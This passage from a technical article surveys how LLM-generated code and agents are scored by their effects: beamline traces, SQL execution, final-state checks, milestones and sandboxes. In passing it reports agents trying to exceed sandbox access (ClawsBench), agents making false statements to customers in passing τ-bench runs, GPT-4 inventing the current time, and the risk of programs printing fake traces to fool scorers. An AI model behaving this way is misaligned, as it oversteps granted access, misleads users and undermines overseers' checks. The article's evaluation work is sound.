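CodeBLEU can also favour the worse prompt when someone is trying to improve a single model. The team ran several models on the complex tasks with two system prompts describing the beamline's functions, one of about 5,000 words and one of about 2,000. With the shorter prompt, Qwen2.5-Coder's behaviour score rose from 42.7 to 72.0 and its strict accuracy from 5% to 45%, but its CodeBLEU fell from 57.0 to 51.3. The agent version of Athene-v2 rose from 53.3 to 79.5 for behaviour and fell from 55.8 to 48.2 for CodeBLEU.

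These are averages, and one of the published examples shows how a text-based score can favour the wrong program. For the twelve-point grid scan, Athene-v2's program is the reference with `xabs` and `yabs`, which move the sample *to* a position, changed to `xr` and `yr`, which move it *by* a distance. Each move therefore adds to the last, and a sample that starts at the origin ends up 1.8 mm across and 3.6 mm up, far outside the 0.3 mm by 0.6 mm area the user asked for. GPT-5's program scans the grid in a zigzag to save motor movement, and if the sample starts at the origin, it measures all twelve points. Any edit-based score will still rate Athene-v2's program higher, because it is only six character edits away from the reference, while GPT-5's program doesn't share a single line with it.

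The behaviour score correctly ranks the zigzag above the runaway scan, but only narrowly, at 65.4 to 53.1. The zigzag loses marks because it visits the points in a different order from the reference. This comparison uses EnvTrace's own score as the standard, and that score has errors too, so some of the disagreement with CodeBLEU will come from errors in the behaviour score. The behaviour score is more accurate in other cases. For another map scan, GPT-4o called a different scanning function from the one in the reference and added comments, and all 94 recorded state changes matched.

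### Judging one program

Testing whether a metric can judge a single program requires scoring many programs individually and checking which of them work. Chen and colleagues did this on a small scale in their 2021 HumanEval paper, plotting the BLEU scores of Codex's correct and wrong programs for four randomly chosen problems. The two distributions overlapped so much that no cut-off would have separated them, and wrong programs often scored higher than correct ones.

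Zhou and colleagues did it on a larger scale in 2023, again with programs by Codex, for HumanEval problems in four programming languages. One of their measures is Kendall's tau, which compares pairs of programs written for the same problem:

$$\tau=\frac{\text{pairs in the right order}-\text{pairs in the wrong order}}{\text{pairs in the right order}+\text{pairs in the wrong order}}.$$

Since a program either passes the tests or doesn't, each pair consists of one program that passes and one that fails. The share of pairs in the right order is (1 + τ)/2, which is easier to interpret than τ and would be 50% for guessing.

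| Language | BLEU | CodeBLEU | CodeBERTScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Java | 74% | 75% | 78% |
| Python | 70% | 68% | 71% |
| JavaScript | 62% | 63% | 66% |
| C++ | 56% | 59% | 66% |

CodeBERTScore, the evaluators' own embedding metric, beats the other two every time, but in Python it still gives the failing program the higher score in 29% of pairs. CodeBLEU adds syntax trees and data-flow graphs but does little or no better than plain BLEU. Ranking a pair is also easier than accepting or rejecting a single program, which requires a cut-off that works across problems, even though some problems attract higher scores than others.

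The text metrics predict developers' opinions of code better than they predict its behaviour. Zhou and colleagues also used the developers' grades from CoNaLa and found rank correlations of 0.54 for BLEU, 0.50 for CodeBLEU and 0.66 for CodeBERTScore. On the Python problems with tests, the correlations were 0.35, 0.33 and 0.42. The comparison is rough because the datasets differ. The grades for single snippets are also unreliable, as there were only about 4.5 per snippet. Evtikhiev and Sokolov had declined to analyse single snippets because earlier research suggested that a stable score takes at least 15 grades.

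Those models are now old, but a recent study with a better test of behaviour found much the same thing. In *Beyond BLEU*, Näumann, Keidel and colleagues (2026) studied decompilation, the translation of machine-level code back into a higher-level form. They used a tool called Csmith to generate 1,024 random C programs, each of which computes a checksum from intermediate values throughout its run. They compiled each program, had Meta's LLM Compiler translate the result back, then compiled and ran the translation. A matching checksum counted as success, and it is harder to get by luck than a single matching final output. For the text scores, they compared the original machine-level code with the version compiled from the translation.

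They did this at two compiler settings, one without optimisation and one with heavy optimisation. The scores below are averages on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Setting and metric | Correct translations | Wrong translations | Correlation with correctness |
|---|---|---|---|
| No optimisation, BLEU | 0.77 | 0.77 | −0.03 |
| No optimisation, CodeBLEU | 0.84 | 0.85 | −0.05 |
| Heavy optimisation, BLEU | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.18 |
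| Heavy optimisation, CodeBLEU | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.35 |

Without optimisation, neither metric's score tells you anything about whether the translation works. The correlation of 0.35 in the last row is not negligible, although Näumann and colleagues describe the correlations that way overall. If the scores are roughly bell-shaped, it means that a correct translation outscores a wrong one about 72% of the time, close to what Zhou and colleagues found for Python. This is still far from enough to decide whether a program is safe to run.

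The correlations exclude translations that didn't compile, which might have received lower scores from a text metric. Those lower scores would add little, however, because the compiler already detects these failures. Random C programs translated into machine code are also very different from instrument scripts, so the exact numbers may not apply to such scripts.

In *Simulation Code Generation for Fluid Systems using Large Language Models*, Stürmer, Knack and colleagues (2026) asked ten models to write code that turns a description of pipes, pumps and tanks into a working simulation, either in WNTR, a Python library for water networks, or in the modelling language Modelica. Their text-based measures were the similarity of CodeBERT embeddings and two scores for how well the function calls and their arguments matched a hand-written reference, rather than BLEU or CodeBLEU. To measure behaviour,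 they ran the generated simulation beside the reference one and calculated the share of components whose pressures, flows or levels stayed within 5% of the reference on average.

The embedding similarity had a negligible correlation with every other measure, and the team dropped it from the rest of the analysis. Code could score well on call matching and still behave incorrectly, even though this metric checks the functions and values that determine the result. On the water networks, Qwen3-Coder-Next had a call score of 0.86 out of 1 and an argument score of 0.77, and its code ran in 89% of cases, but none of the components behaved correctly. When the same model worked as an agent that could keep revising its code until it ran, the call score rose to 0.90 and the share of correct components rose to 6%. Kimi K2.5, working in the same way, had a lower call score of 0.84 but got 38% of components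 right, although that figure varied widely between runs.

A single wrong unit conversion can cause this disagreement, since it leaves every call in place but makes every value that depends on it wrong. Still, the low correlations in this study are partly due to the models' poor performance. None of the Modelica code simulated a single component correctly, and a behaviour score that is nearly always zero can't correlate strongly with anything. The benchmark is also small, with three water networks and four Modelica systems.

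### Database queries

Researchers who work on *text-to-SQL* have dealt with this disagreement for longer than most. Their models turn a question such as "which samples were heated above 100°C?" into a query in SQL, the standard language for databases. One traditional measure compares the structure of the query with that of a reference query. Another, *execution accuracy*, runs both queries on a database and compares the tables they return. Queries like this one only read data, so there are no state changes to trace.

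Execution accuracy sounds like the obvious choice, but it depends heavily on what happens to be in the database. Suppose that the table `runs` has two rows:

| sample | temp |
|---|---|
| A | 25 |
| B | 200 |

The first of these queries is the reference, and the other two are wrong:

```
SELECT sample FROM runs WHERE temp > 100
SELECT sample FROM runs ORDER BY temp DESC LIMIT 1
SELECT sample FROM runs WHERE temp > 50
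```

The second query finds the hottest sample, whatever its temperature, and the third uses the wrong limit. On this table, all three queries return B, so both wrong ones pass the execution accuracy test. Adding a sample at 150°C exposes only the second query, which still returns just B, while adding one at 80°C exposes only the third.

Comparing structure catches the second query. However, the usual structure measure for Spider, a widely used text-to-SQL benchmark, accepts the third because it ignores the values in conditions. CodeBLEU's syntax trees miss a wrong motor position for the same reason. The Spider measure can also reject a correct query that is phrased differently, such as one with `NOT temp <= 100`.

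Zhong, Yu and Klein (2020), in *Semantic Evaluation for Text-to-SQL with Distilled Test Suites*, also run the queries but choose the data more carefully. They generate many random databases and a set of near misses for each reference query, for example by changing a number or dropping a condition. Then they keep a small collection of databases that distinguishes the reference from as many near misses as possible. A model's query has to return the right result on every database in the collection. In the example, the collection would need something like both extra samples.

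"Semantic Evaluation for Text-to-SQL with Distilled Test Suites" scored 21 models from Spider's leaderboard by running their queries on test databases. In a manual check of 100 examples, this method was right every time. Measured against it, Spider's structure comparison had a false-failure rate (correct queries marked wrong) of 2.5% on average and 8.1% for the worst-affected model. This uneven spread affects rankings more than the average does, because a model that writes correct queries in an unusual style is marked down more than its rivals.

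Testing queries on a finite collection of databases can't completely rule out false passes. *SpotIt* (2025) uses formal verification, in which a solver searches systematically for a database, up to a limited size, on which the two queries give different results. The search found differences that the ordinary execution test had missed when it was applied to ten text-to-SQL methods on BIRD, a newer benchmark. In some of these cases, the model's query was right and the reference query was wrong.

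Such errors are common. *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards* (2026) reports that experts found mistakes in 52.8% of the examples in a widely used subset of BIRD. The researchers corrected a sample of BIRD's questions and reference queries and rescored 16 systems, some of which moved by as many as nine places in the ranking. A stricter equivalence test does not solve this problem, because when the reference query is wrong, it rejects the correct answer more reliably.

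## Choosing which effects to check

A database query that only reads has one result to score, the table it returns. A program that runs an instrument or edits a customer's order can have many effects, so whoever builds the scorer must decide which to check. Checking too few lets wrong programs pass, while checking too many fails correct programs that do the task differently.

### Three programs with the same final state

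Suppose a sample on a motorised stage should get one second of X-rays at position +10 and none anywhere else. A shutter blocks the beam until a command opens it. The motor starts at 0 with the shutter closed, and the reference solution is

```
motor.move_to(10)
shutter.open()
wait(1)
shutter.close()
```

One model swaps the first two lines, so the beam hits everything between 0 and +10 while the stage moves. Another model sends the motor to 100 by mistake, corrects it to 10 and then continues like the reference. If a detector stands in the way at 60, the stage hits it. Without the times, the traces are:

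```
reference:      (motor, 10)      (shutter, open)  (shutter, closed)
early shutter:  (shutter, open)  (motor, 10)      (shutter, closed)
trip to 100:    (motor, 100)     (motor, 10)      (shutter, open)  (shutter, closed)
```

The least detailed check covers only what a program prints or returns. If these commands print nothing, the check cannot distinguish the three programs from each other or from an empty program. An output check suits tasks that ask for an answer, but it can still be too strict about format, for example accepting "10" but rejecting "10.0 mm".

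A final-state check catches a motor in the wrong place or a shutter left open. It accepts all three programs here because each ends with the motor at +10 and the shutter closed. It can also be too strict if the instruction doesn't specify part of the final state, such as where the motor should rest afterwards. What the check catches depends partly on which variables the simulator includes in its state. If the simulator kept a running total of the X-ray dose at each position, the final state would reveal the early shutter opening, but not the move to 100.

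Comparing every state change in order separates all three programs. However, it also fails a program that moves to 9 and then to 10, which can be a sensible way to take up slack in the drive. Like the trace of the trip to 100, this trace has one extra motor entry before the right one, and a plain comparison doesn't show which extra move is dangerous. Van der Vleuten and colleagues score beamline code at this level of detail.

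The most detailed record also includes the program's internal variables, which can expose a mistake before it has any effect. For example, a program might refuse to move the motor beyond a safety limit but set that limit to 1000 instead of 100. With a target of 10, its trace is correct and only the variable is wrong. But the reference solution above has no variables to compare, and two correct programs can reach the same commands through different calculations. Internal values are therefore more useful for debugging than for scoring. Running the program again with a target of 500 would expose the wrong limit from the state changes alone.

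### Final-state checks in practice

*MIST* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) scores the same code by its text and by the state it produces. The benchmark consists of spoken conversations with an assistant in a simulated smart home, where the model writes code to control lights, locks, ovens and other devices. Alongside exact match, it reports "execution match", which runs the code and requires every device setting and saved routine to match the reference state.

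| Model | Exact match (%) | Correct home state (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 65.56 | 79.53 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.95 | 78.61 |
| Baseline that changes nothing | – | 71.62 |
| Qwen 2 Audio | 0.45 | 60.94 |
| Qwen 3 Omni | 47.19 | 59.86 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 42.50 | 57.30 |
| Soundwave | 2.26 | 49.83 |

In 14% of cases, Gemini 2.5 Pro left the home in the correct state with code that didn't match the reference text. Most of these are the false failures expected from exact-match scoring.

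The baseline, which leaves the home as it was after the previous turn, scores 71.62%, better than every model tested except the two larger Gemini models. Many requests call for no change, because the user asks about a device's status, wants something that is already done, or needs to say which of two bedrooms they mean. Qwen 2 Audio's 60.94% is therefore little evidence that it can run a home. Part of that score may come from code that crashes, since that also leaves the lights as they were. The paper is inconsistent about which turns it counts, because it says both measures cover only turns that need code but attributes the baseline's score to turns that need no action. Anyone building a final-state scorer should run an empty program through it and report separately the tasks that program passes.

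MIST also has a small version of the path problem. If a user says "actually, I meant 30" after the assistant has set a speaker's volume to 50, the model is supposed to restore the old volume first and then set it to 30. Few users would mind if it went straight to 30, which gives the same final state. Execution match accepts this shortcut, but exact match doesn't.

*τ-bench* compares final databases and adds an output check, which requires the agent's messages to contain any information the customer asked for. In one task, a customer wants to return a water bottle and exchange two other items. If she can do only one, she wants whichever saves more money, and she wants to know both amounts. A run passes if the only change to the database is the return of the bottle and the agent's messages contain "54.04" and "41.64". The output check is crude, since an agent that swapped the two amounts would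 still pass.

*One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) uses much the same design for 507 business tasks. The agent may read and write in any order as long as the final database is correct. 30 of the tasks also have a yes-or-no criterion for the agent's final reply.

Requiring an identical database also catches unwanted changes that a scorer checking only for the requested change would miss, such as a second order cancelled by accident. AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents write programs to operate nine simulated apps, tests for both completion and unintended changes, according to *When Interfaces Speak*.

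In *Agent-Diff*, Pysklo, Zhuravel and Watson (2026) show how to do this without storing a complete expected database. They copy the database before and after a run and list the rows that the agent added, deleted or changed. Each task has a set of expected changes, and any change outside that set fails the run, except in fields such as "last updated" that vary anyway. In one task, the agent has to find two copies of a file about Argentina's economic crisis, delete the misfiled one and tag the other. An agent that deleted both copies would fail, even though the misfiled one is gone. Pysklo and colleagues say that τ-bench doesn't check for unrelated changes, but this seems to be a mistake, because τ-bench requires the whole database to match the expected one.

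None of these checks covers how the agent reached the final state. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that an agent could issue a return without asking the customer to confirm it, which breaks the shop's policy but leaves the database correct. *Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) used GPT-5 as a judge and found violations in 27% to 78% of successful τ-bench runs. Many of these were false statements to customers, which would not appear in a record of state changes either. Some violations also matter much less than others. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) found violations in 48 of 58 perfect-score runs on a successor benchmark, but one of the rules it checks only forbids an agent from writing to the user and calling a tool in the same message.

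### Checking each write

*ARE* (2025), from researchers at Meta, checks the path an agent takes. Its platform for simulated environments, Agents Research Environments, includes a benchmark called Gaia2 that gives agents tasks on a simulated smartphone. The scorer compares the agent's *writes*, the actions that change an app's data, with a list that a human annotator prepared.

The Meta team's main argument is that checking every write gives more control than comparing final states, because it amounts to comparing the state after each write. Their example is an agent that adds a calendar event with the wrong location and then corrects it. The final calendar is the same as if the agent had made no mistake, but the mistake can matter for safety. If the app had already sent invitations, for example, some guests might go to the wrong address. The team also found a list of writes easier for people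 to read and annotate than a list of differences between two states.

This approach assumes that each task has only one correct set of writes. Sending a message through the Messages app fails if the annotator used the Chats app, so the task has to make the user's preference clear. Annotators record which actions depend on which others, so independent actions can come in any order. A beamline scan is harder to annotate this way if the scientist doesn't care about the order of the points, because a strictly ordered list would again penalise a zigzag.

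The ARE scorer ignores *reads*, such as searching emails or opening a contact. Reads don't change the state, and different searches can lead to the same correct writes. This is usually safe, because an agent that looks up the wrong person will probably message the wrong person too.

Checking only the answer is less safe when an agent can get it right without looking. Hu, Lucchetti and colleagues (2023), in *Deploying and Evaluating LLMs to Program Service Mobile Robots*, give the example of asking a robot how many conference rooms have no markers. A program that always answers "two" will sometimes be right, so they also require the robot to visit every room and look. *Robo-Instruct* (2024) describes a similar task from the same benchmark, in which the robot must check classrooms until it finds the one with no whiteboard, then bring a marker from that room. Gaia2 also includes questions, such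 as which city most of the user's friends live in, and it accepts any series of reads that leads to the right answer. A lucky guess is less likely there because there may be many possible cities.

Reads can also do harm. An agent might open private messages unrelated to its task. On an X-ray instrument, a read can also be a write, because taking an image to find the sample exposes the sample to X-rays. A scorer for such an instrument should record each exposure as an effect, even if the programmer thinks of it as a measurement.

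The simulator can also enforce rules about the path. Zeng and colleagues turn a company's policies into database triggers, small programs that run on every write and reject any that breaks a policy. The scorer can then compare only final states, because no forbidden write can have taken place along the way. A simulated beamline could similarly reject commands to move the motor while the shutter is open. But that rule would apply to every task, so it would also block scans that are meant to move the sample through an open beam. A rejected command also leaves no state change, so the simulator has to log it separately if a dangerous attempt should count against the program. This matters if the real instrument would have carried out the command.

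### Comparing with a reference or stating conditions

A scorer can compare a run with a reference, or it can check conditions that every correct run must meet. For the shutter task, one condition in plain words is: "whenever the shutter is open, the motor is at +10, and the shutter opens at some point." *Linear temporal logic*, a notation for statements about sequences of events, expresses this with **G** for "at every moment" and **F** for "at some moment". If *o* means that the shutter is open and *p* that the motor is at +10, the condition is

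$$\mathbf{G}(o\rightarrow p)\;\wedge\;\mathbf{F}\,o.$$

The early-shutter program breaks the condition with its first command. The reference meets it, and so does the harmless program that stops at 9 on the way to 10. Without the second half of the condition, an empty program would also pass, because it never opens the shutter and so can't open it in the wrong place.

The trip to 100 also passes, because the condition doesn't limit where the motor may go while the shutter is closed. Adding **G**(*x* ≤ 20), where *x* is the motor's position, would reject it. A comparison with the reference would have flagged that trip without anyone anticipating it, but it would also have flagged the stop at 9. Conditions catch only the faults their author anticipated. This example needs at least one more condition, which is that the shutter is closed at the end.

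#### RoboEval

Hu and colleagues' RoboEval benchmark applies conditions like these to programs for robots that carry objects and messages around a building. Its simulator records the robot's actions, including questions and observations, so its traces contain reads as well as state changes. The benchmark has 16 tasks, each with five wordings. Each program runs from several starting situations, each with its own condition.

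In one task, the robot must go to Alice's office, ask whether she would like to have lunch now and, if she says yes, tell her to meet the user in the lobby. For the case where she says yes, the condition is that the robot goes to the office, later asks about lunch, and after that tells her where to meet. Hu and colleagues write this in a simplified notation, shown here with words in place of their abbreviations:

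```
trace.AfterFirst(go to office).AfterFirst(ask about lunch).Exists(say where to meet)
```

If Alice says no, this expression must be false, and the robot must still have asked her after reaching the office. Hu and colleagues found that writing a separate condition for each case was easier and less error-prone than writing one formula for both.

This example still has a gap. Suppose that as soon as the robot arrives, it tells Alice to come to the lobby, then asks whether she wants lunch, and repeats the message only if she says yes. That robot meets the condition in both cases, even though it invited her before hearing her answer. Another condition could forbid this, but somebody has to notice the problem first.

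The most common failure in RoboEval shows why it helps to check where the robot acts as well as what it says. Many tasks end with "come back and tell me...", and programs often fail to record where the robot started. They then deliver the report in the wrong place or send the robot to a room that doesn't exist. Checking only the message could miss a report delivered in the wrong place.

#### ToolSandbox

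Lu, Holleis and colleagues (2024), in *TOOLSANDBOX*, use *milestones*, events that must happen, and *minefields*, events that must not. Their benchmark, from Apple, tests assistants that operate a simulated phone. In one task, the user wants to send a text message, but the phone's cellular service is off. The milestones are:

1. The cellular setting changes to on.
2. The agent searches the contacts with the right details, before or after milestone 1.
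3. The agent calls the function for sending a message with the right values, after milestones 1 and 2.
4. The message database contains a message with exactly the right number and roughly the right text, after milestone 3.

The scorer pairs each milestone with a moment in the run, keeping to the required order, and looks for the pairing that gives the highest average similarity. With *m* milestones, this is

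$$\text{score}=\left(\max_f\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\text{sim}(v_i,s_{f(i)})\right)\times[\text{no minefield occurs}],$$

where *vᵢ* is a milestone, *s* with subscript *f*(*i*) is the moment paired with it, and the similarity runs from 0 to 1. The bracket is 1 if the run avoids every minefield and 0 otherwise. In one test, the agent has no way to find out the current time, so calling the function that calculates a time difference is a minefield. GPT-4 made up the current time and called it anyway, which reduced its score to 0.

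Lu and colleagues can also forbid changes to a particular database between two milestones. The same kind of rule would suit the shutter task, where the motor must not move between the shutter's opening and closing.

The average shows how far an agent got, but it is a poor way to judge whether the agent succeeded. An agent that turns on the service and finds the contact but never sends the message could still get about half marks. Milestones also take a lot of work to write. Two experts prepared the 1,032 test scenarios, one writing them and the other trying to complete them as an agent would. Lu and colleagues say that milestones require deep knowledge of the tools and many rounds of revision, which makes the benchmark hard to expand.

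### What a pass rate under strict conditions means

*Executable but Wrong* (Ding, 2026), a preprint on engrXiv, reports that 81% of generated music programs compiled but only 16% met every hard condition. The programs were written in Strudel, a language for writing musical patterns in a web browser, so their traces list notes and drum hits instead of changes to a lasting state. Ding gave 200 prompts to four models, five times each, producing 4,000 outputs.

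The conditions covered tempo, when notes may start, pitch range and the number of notes. In Ding's example, the user asks for a kick drum on every quarter of a cycle, so the start time of each kick must be a multiple of 1/4. The program compiles and plays, but it starts every kick 1/8 of a cycle late.

The gap between 81% and 16% includes programs with incomplete traces, so it isn't the share of programs that ran and did the wrong thing. Of the 4,000 outputs, 3,241 compiled and 2,561 produced a complete trace of both required tracks. Ding treats an incomplete trace as "unknown", not as a violation. The scorer found a broken condition in 1,909 outputs, or 48% of the total.

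The average also combines two groups of prompts with very different results. Half came from controlled templates and half from requests by experts. Of the 970 complete traces for the expert prompts, 969 broke a condition, so at most one of the 639 successful programs came from that half. The success rate was about 32% for the controlled prompts and practically zero for the expert ones. Ding attributes the expert result partly to requests with more conditions and partly to an interface that required exact track names. A program might play the right notes and still fail because it named a track differently. The 16% therefore depends on the scorer's naming rules as well as on the models, and it can't be carried over to instrument code.

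The study offers better evidence that conditions can also explain a failure. Ding had GLM-5.2 try to repair 600 failing programs. It fixed 5% of them when given only a general failure message. It fixed 16% when the feedback identified the broken condition, the note that broke it and the relevant part of the code, and included an instruction to preserve the conditions already met. DeepSeek V4 Pro improved from 4% to 19%.

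### Matching the check to the task

A final-state check is enough if the user wouldn't care how a run reached that state, which is usually true of changing a delivery address. The check should cover the whole database to catch unwanted changes, and the test should start from a state in which doing nothing fails. If the task also asks for an answer, the scorer needs to check that too, preferably from several starting states so that a guess won't keep working.

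If a program can cause harm before it finishes, the scorer should check a separate condition for each serious harm throughout the run. A program that breaks any of these conditions should fail, however good the rest of its run is. For the shutter task, the conditions would limit where the motor may go and when the beam may be on, and the scorer would also check that the exposure took place and the shutter closed. These conditions are useful even if the scorer also compares the run with a reference, because averaging a score over many state changes can make one dangerous move look like a small error.

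When the path matters, the best way to check it depends on how many paths are correct. A calibration procedure with prescribed steps has one correct sequence, or a few, so comparing its state changes with reference runs is simple and catches mistakes that nobody predicted. A map of twelve points has 479,001,600 possible orders, even if the program visits each point only once. If the order doesn't matter, requiring one measurement at each point, with the shutter closed between points, is easier than collecting reference runs. If the sample changes as it heats up or dries out, the order matters, and the instruction should specify it before anyone scores a program against it.

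## Building the test environment and recording the run

A scorer that judges code by its effects needs a place to run the code and a record of what happened there. The procedure has six steps:

1. Reset the simulator to a known state.
2. Start the generated program in isolation.
3. Let it act through the same commands and connections as on the real system.
4. Log each state change from outside the program.
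5. Stop when the program has finished or a time limit has expired.
6. Store the trace, then delete the environment.

The reference solution goes through the same steps, because the scorer needs its trace too.

### Reset and isolation

The reset matters because a program's effects persist after it finishes. Athene-v2's faulty grid scan, for example, left the sample far from the origin. If the next program moves the sample by fixed distances from there, it will measure the wrong points, even though it might have been correct starting from the origin.

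*Planarian* (2026), a paper on managing agents' state, divides what an agent can change into the local machine's files and running processes, and the state of external network services. A reset has to cover all of these. Restoring the files isn't enough if the last program left a process running that still sends commands to the motor.

Building a new environment for every run is usually safer than cleaning up an old one. Pysklo and colleagues give each run its own set of database tables, filled from the same template, so many runs can go on at once without affecting each other. *AgentS4D* (2026), a benchmark of the risks agents create while they work, starts each run in a new *container*, an isolated package of software with its own files and processes. The evaluator exports the traces and state summaries before deleting the container. If the researchers keep a container for debugging, they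 don't reuse it.

*CodeAlchemy* (Gupta, Prasad and Panda, 2026) describes a stricter kind of isolation, used to run millions of programs to produce training data for code models. The sandbox sends everything a program writes to temporary memory, so nothing reaches the disk. Programs often need extra packages, so the sandbox starts with an installation stage that has access to a list of trusted package sites. It then ends every process from that stage and cuts off the network before running the program itself. An instrument script needs a network connection to the simulated devices, but no other.

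The sandbox also limits each program to 30 GB of memory, 30 processes and 30 seconds of processor time. Instrument scripts also need a limit on elapsed time, since a script that waits forever uses almost no processor time. These limits can affect scores. Anthropic gave agents up to five times the baseline memory on 227 problems from SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software bugs. Scores rose steadily with memory, though only by about 1.5 percentage points. Any comparison of two models should therefore use the same limits for both.

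### EnvTrace's simulator

At the real beamline, scientists type Python commands into an interactive session, and server programs called input-output controllers pass process variables to and from the hardware. Van der Vleuten and colleagues kept the session and the beamline's own Python functions but replaced the controllers with simulated ones running in containers. The simulated controllers provide the same process variables over the same network protocol, so a script written for the beamline runs unchanged in the simulator.

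A simulated motor stores its position and updates it after each move, so a command to move *by* 10 can be calculated from the current position. Devices that don't matter for the test share what the team calls a "black hole" controller. It accepts their commands and does nothing, so a script won't crash because a minor device is missing.

While the program runs, a separate monitoring tool called `camonitor` builds the trace by logging every update to the chosen process variables. The trace of the reference solution for the twelve-point grid scan begins like this, with the names shortened:

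```
(exposure time,   1.0,  09:24:33.402)
(detector,        1,    09:24:36.417)
(detector,        0,    09:24:37.419)
(vertical motor,  0.2,  09:24:38.189)
(detector,        1,    09:24:44.094)
```

The detector's 1 starts an exposure and its 0 ends it, so the first exposure took 1.002 seconds. The program's first two commands move the sample to 0 in both directions, but the log has no entries for them, presumably because the sample was already there. Because the log records only changes, the scorer has to log commands separately if a task requires a particular command even when it changes nothing.

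### Logging from outside the program

A generated program's printed output is unreliable evidence of what the program did. The program can print "moved to 10" after a move that failed, or crash before it prints anything. In either case, a monitor outside the program records what reached the devices.

Gupta and colleagues instead have a language model insert 15 to 25 statements into each program to print variable values, branches taken and passes through loops. These internal traces are meant to teach models how code executes, rather than to score it. If a scorer relied on traces that programs printed themselves, a program could print a perfect trace without moving anything.

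The program should also have no access to the log or the reference solution. *ClawsBench* (2026), which tests office agents in simulated workspaces, compares database states from outside the agent and prevents the agent's process from reading the task files. This precaution is reasonable because the researchers observed agents trying to gain more access than the sandbox allowed.

An outside monitor still records only what it is set up to track. *AgentS4D* sends each task's web, mail and messaging traffic through services that record requests and their side effects, but its containers can also reach the public internet, so an agent that contacted an outside website directly might not appear in those records. EnvTrace monitors the sample stages, the heating stage and the detector, so scoring the shutter would require adding it to the list.

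Logging should continue after the program ends until the devices are idle, up to a fixed time limit, because a motor may still be moving. Crashed runs need a trace too. One of Qwen3-Coder's three programs for the grid scan failed with a Python error and scored 0, which is a fair mark for the task. But only the trace shows whether a program crashed harmlessly on its first line or between opening and closing a shutter, which leaves the beam on. The stored record should also include the program, the error message, the starting state and the simulator's version, so that others can repeat the run.

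### How faithful the simulator must be

EnvTrace's simulator produces no detector images and doesn't model precisely how a sample heats up. Van der Vleuten and colleagues consider it detailed enough to check the order, values and timing of commands, but some errors can't appear in it. If the motors go to the right coordinates but the sample isn't there, the trace looks perfect, although the real image would be empty. An overexposed image also goes unnoticed. A program that chooses its next position based on the last image can't be tested properly.

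Heating is a subtler case. Consider this program, for a stage that starts at 20°C:

```
stage.set_temperature(200)
wait(60)
detector.expose(1)
```

If the real stage heats by 20°C a minute, it needs nine minutes to reach 200°C, but the program takes its image at 40°C. A simulated stage that jumped straight to 200°C would hide this mistake. One with roughly the right heating rate would expose it, but could still miss the error in a program that waits nine minutes when the real stage needs ten to settle.

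The catch-all can also hide errors. A harmful command to a device it handles has no effect in the simulator, and if the catch-all accepts any name, it will also accept misspelled names that the real system would reject.

For business software, Pysklo and colleagues give a precise definition of "faithful enough". A service takes a request *r* in a state *S* and produces a new state and a reply. If *f* is the real service, *f̂* the copy and *R\** the set of requests that the benchmark's tasks use, the copy is good enough when

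$$f(r,S)=\hat f(r,S)\quad\text{for every } r\in R^*\text{ and every state }S.$$

The copy doesn't have to match the real service on any other request, which makes the work manageable. But nobody knows *R\** in advance, because a model may solve a task with a request that the designers didn't expect. If the copy rejects a request that the real service would accept, the result is a false failure.

Builders can check a copy with *conformance tests*, which compare its behaviour with the real service's. The five simulated services in *ClawsBench* have 328 such tests. Even a simulator without physics can take a lot of work. *Toward Scalable Verifiable Reward* (Chuang, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2026) reports that AppWorld needed about 100,000 lines of code, 1,800 unit tests and 14 months.

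That effort makes sense for the values the program reads and branches on, and for the effects the scorer checks. The catch-all can usually handle everything else.

### Checking a plan before the real run

The same simulator can test a script before it runs on the instrument. Van der Vleuten and colleagues built theirs into the VISION assistant, where a scientist can edit the generated code, simulate it and see the trace and any errors. On request, GPT-5 compares the instruction, the code and the trace and comments on them. The check is also useful for code written by people, who often make typing mistakes when working under pressure during their limited time at the beamline.

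A check before a real run should start from the instrument's current state, so VISION loads the latest values from the beamline's archive into the simulator. A scorer instead resets to the same state every time so that results are comparable.

*Gecko* (2026) applies the idea to agents that call software tools. One language model tests its calls on simulated tools and revises them until another model judges the task complete. The successful plan then guides an agent using the real tools. A language model also generates the simulated tools' replies, so the quality of the check depends on how accurately that model imitates the real tools.

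### One starting state or several

Agent benchmarks such as the one by Pysklo and colleagues give each task one starting state, which makes runs easy to compare but can hide mistakes. For example, GPT-5's zigzag scan covers the right twelve points only if the sample starts at the origin. If the sample starts 1 mm to the right and 1 mm up, the zigzag scans an area off by 1 mm in both directions. The reference still scans the right area because it first moves the sample to the origin.

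The reference can also depend on the starting state. Some EnvTrace references set a temperature without switching on the heating stage, on the assumption that it is already on. A few models wrote code that switched it on first, which was harmless but added an entry to the trace and lowered their scores. If the stage had been off, the extra command would have been necessary and the reference would presumably have failed.

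Two or three starting states per task would catch many such cases. At least one should have no device already at its target, so that a missing command shows up in the trace. The scorer has to rerun the reference from each state, because the reference trace will change too. If a task depends on an assumption, such as the stage being on, the instruction should mention it.

### Real or simulated time

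EnvTrace runs in real time. Its reference grid scan took about 89 seconds, of which exposures took only 12. Testing 31 models and variants three times on each of the 20 complex tasks requires 1,860 runs. If each run took 89 seconds, running them one after another would take about 46 hours. An experiment with an hour of heating would take much longer to test.

To save time, the scorer reuses the stored trace if a piece of code has run before. This is safe only if the starting state and the simulator are unchanged, so the cache should look up traces by code, starting state and simulator version. Caching also hides small timing differences between runs, which matters when timing is part of the score.

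Another option is to speed up the clock. In *ARE*, an agent that has nothing to do calls a "wait" tool, and the simulation jumps from one scheduled event to the next. Scenarios that would take hours can finish in minutes. A Python script is harder to speed up because it normally waits by the computer's clock. If the simulated heating stage runs ten times faster but the script's clock doesn't, the faulty program above still waits one real minute. The stage gets ten simulated minutes of heating in that time and reaches 200°C, so the program passes. The simulator therefore has to control the script's clock as well as the devices'.

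If an agent makes decisions during the run, its thinking time can also affect the result. Some benchmarks, including τ-bench, pause the environment while the model thinks. In *ARE*, the simulated clock keeps running, so a message can arrive or a deadline can pass before the agent acts. In one task, the agent has to ask colleagues who will order a cab, then order one itself if nobody replies within three minutes.

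With a live clock, problems with the hosting service, such as outages and request limits, would also count against a model. The Meta team therefore uses *simulated generation time*. The simulation pauses while the model produces its response, and then the clock moves forward by the time the successful response took, excluding time lost to repeated server errors.

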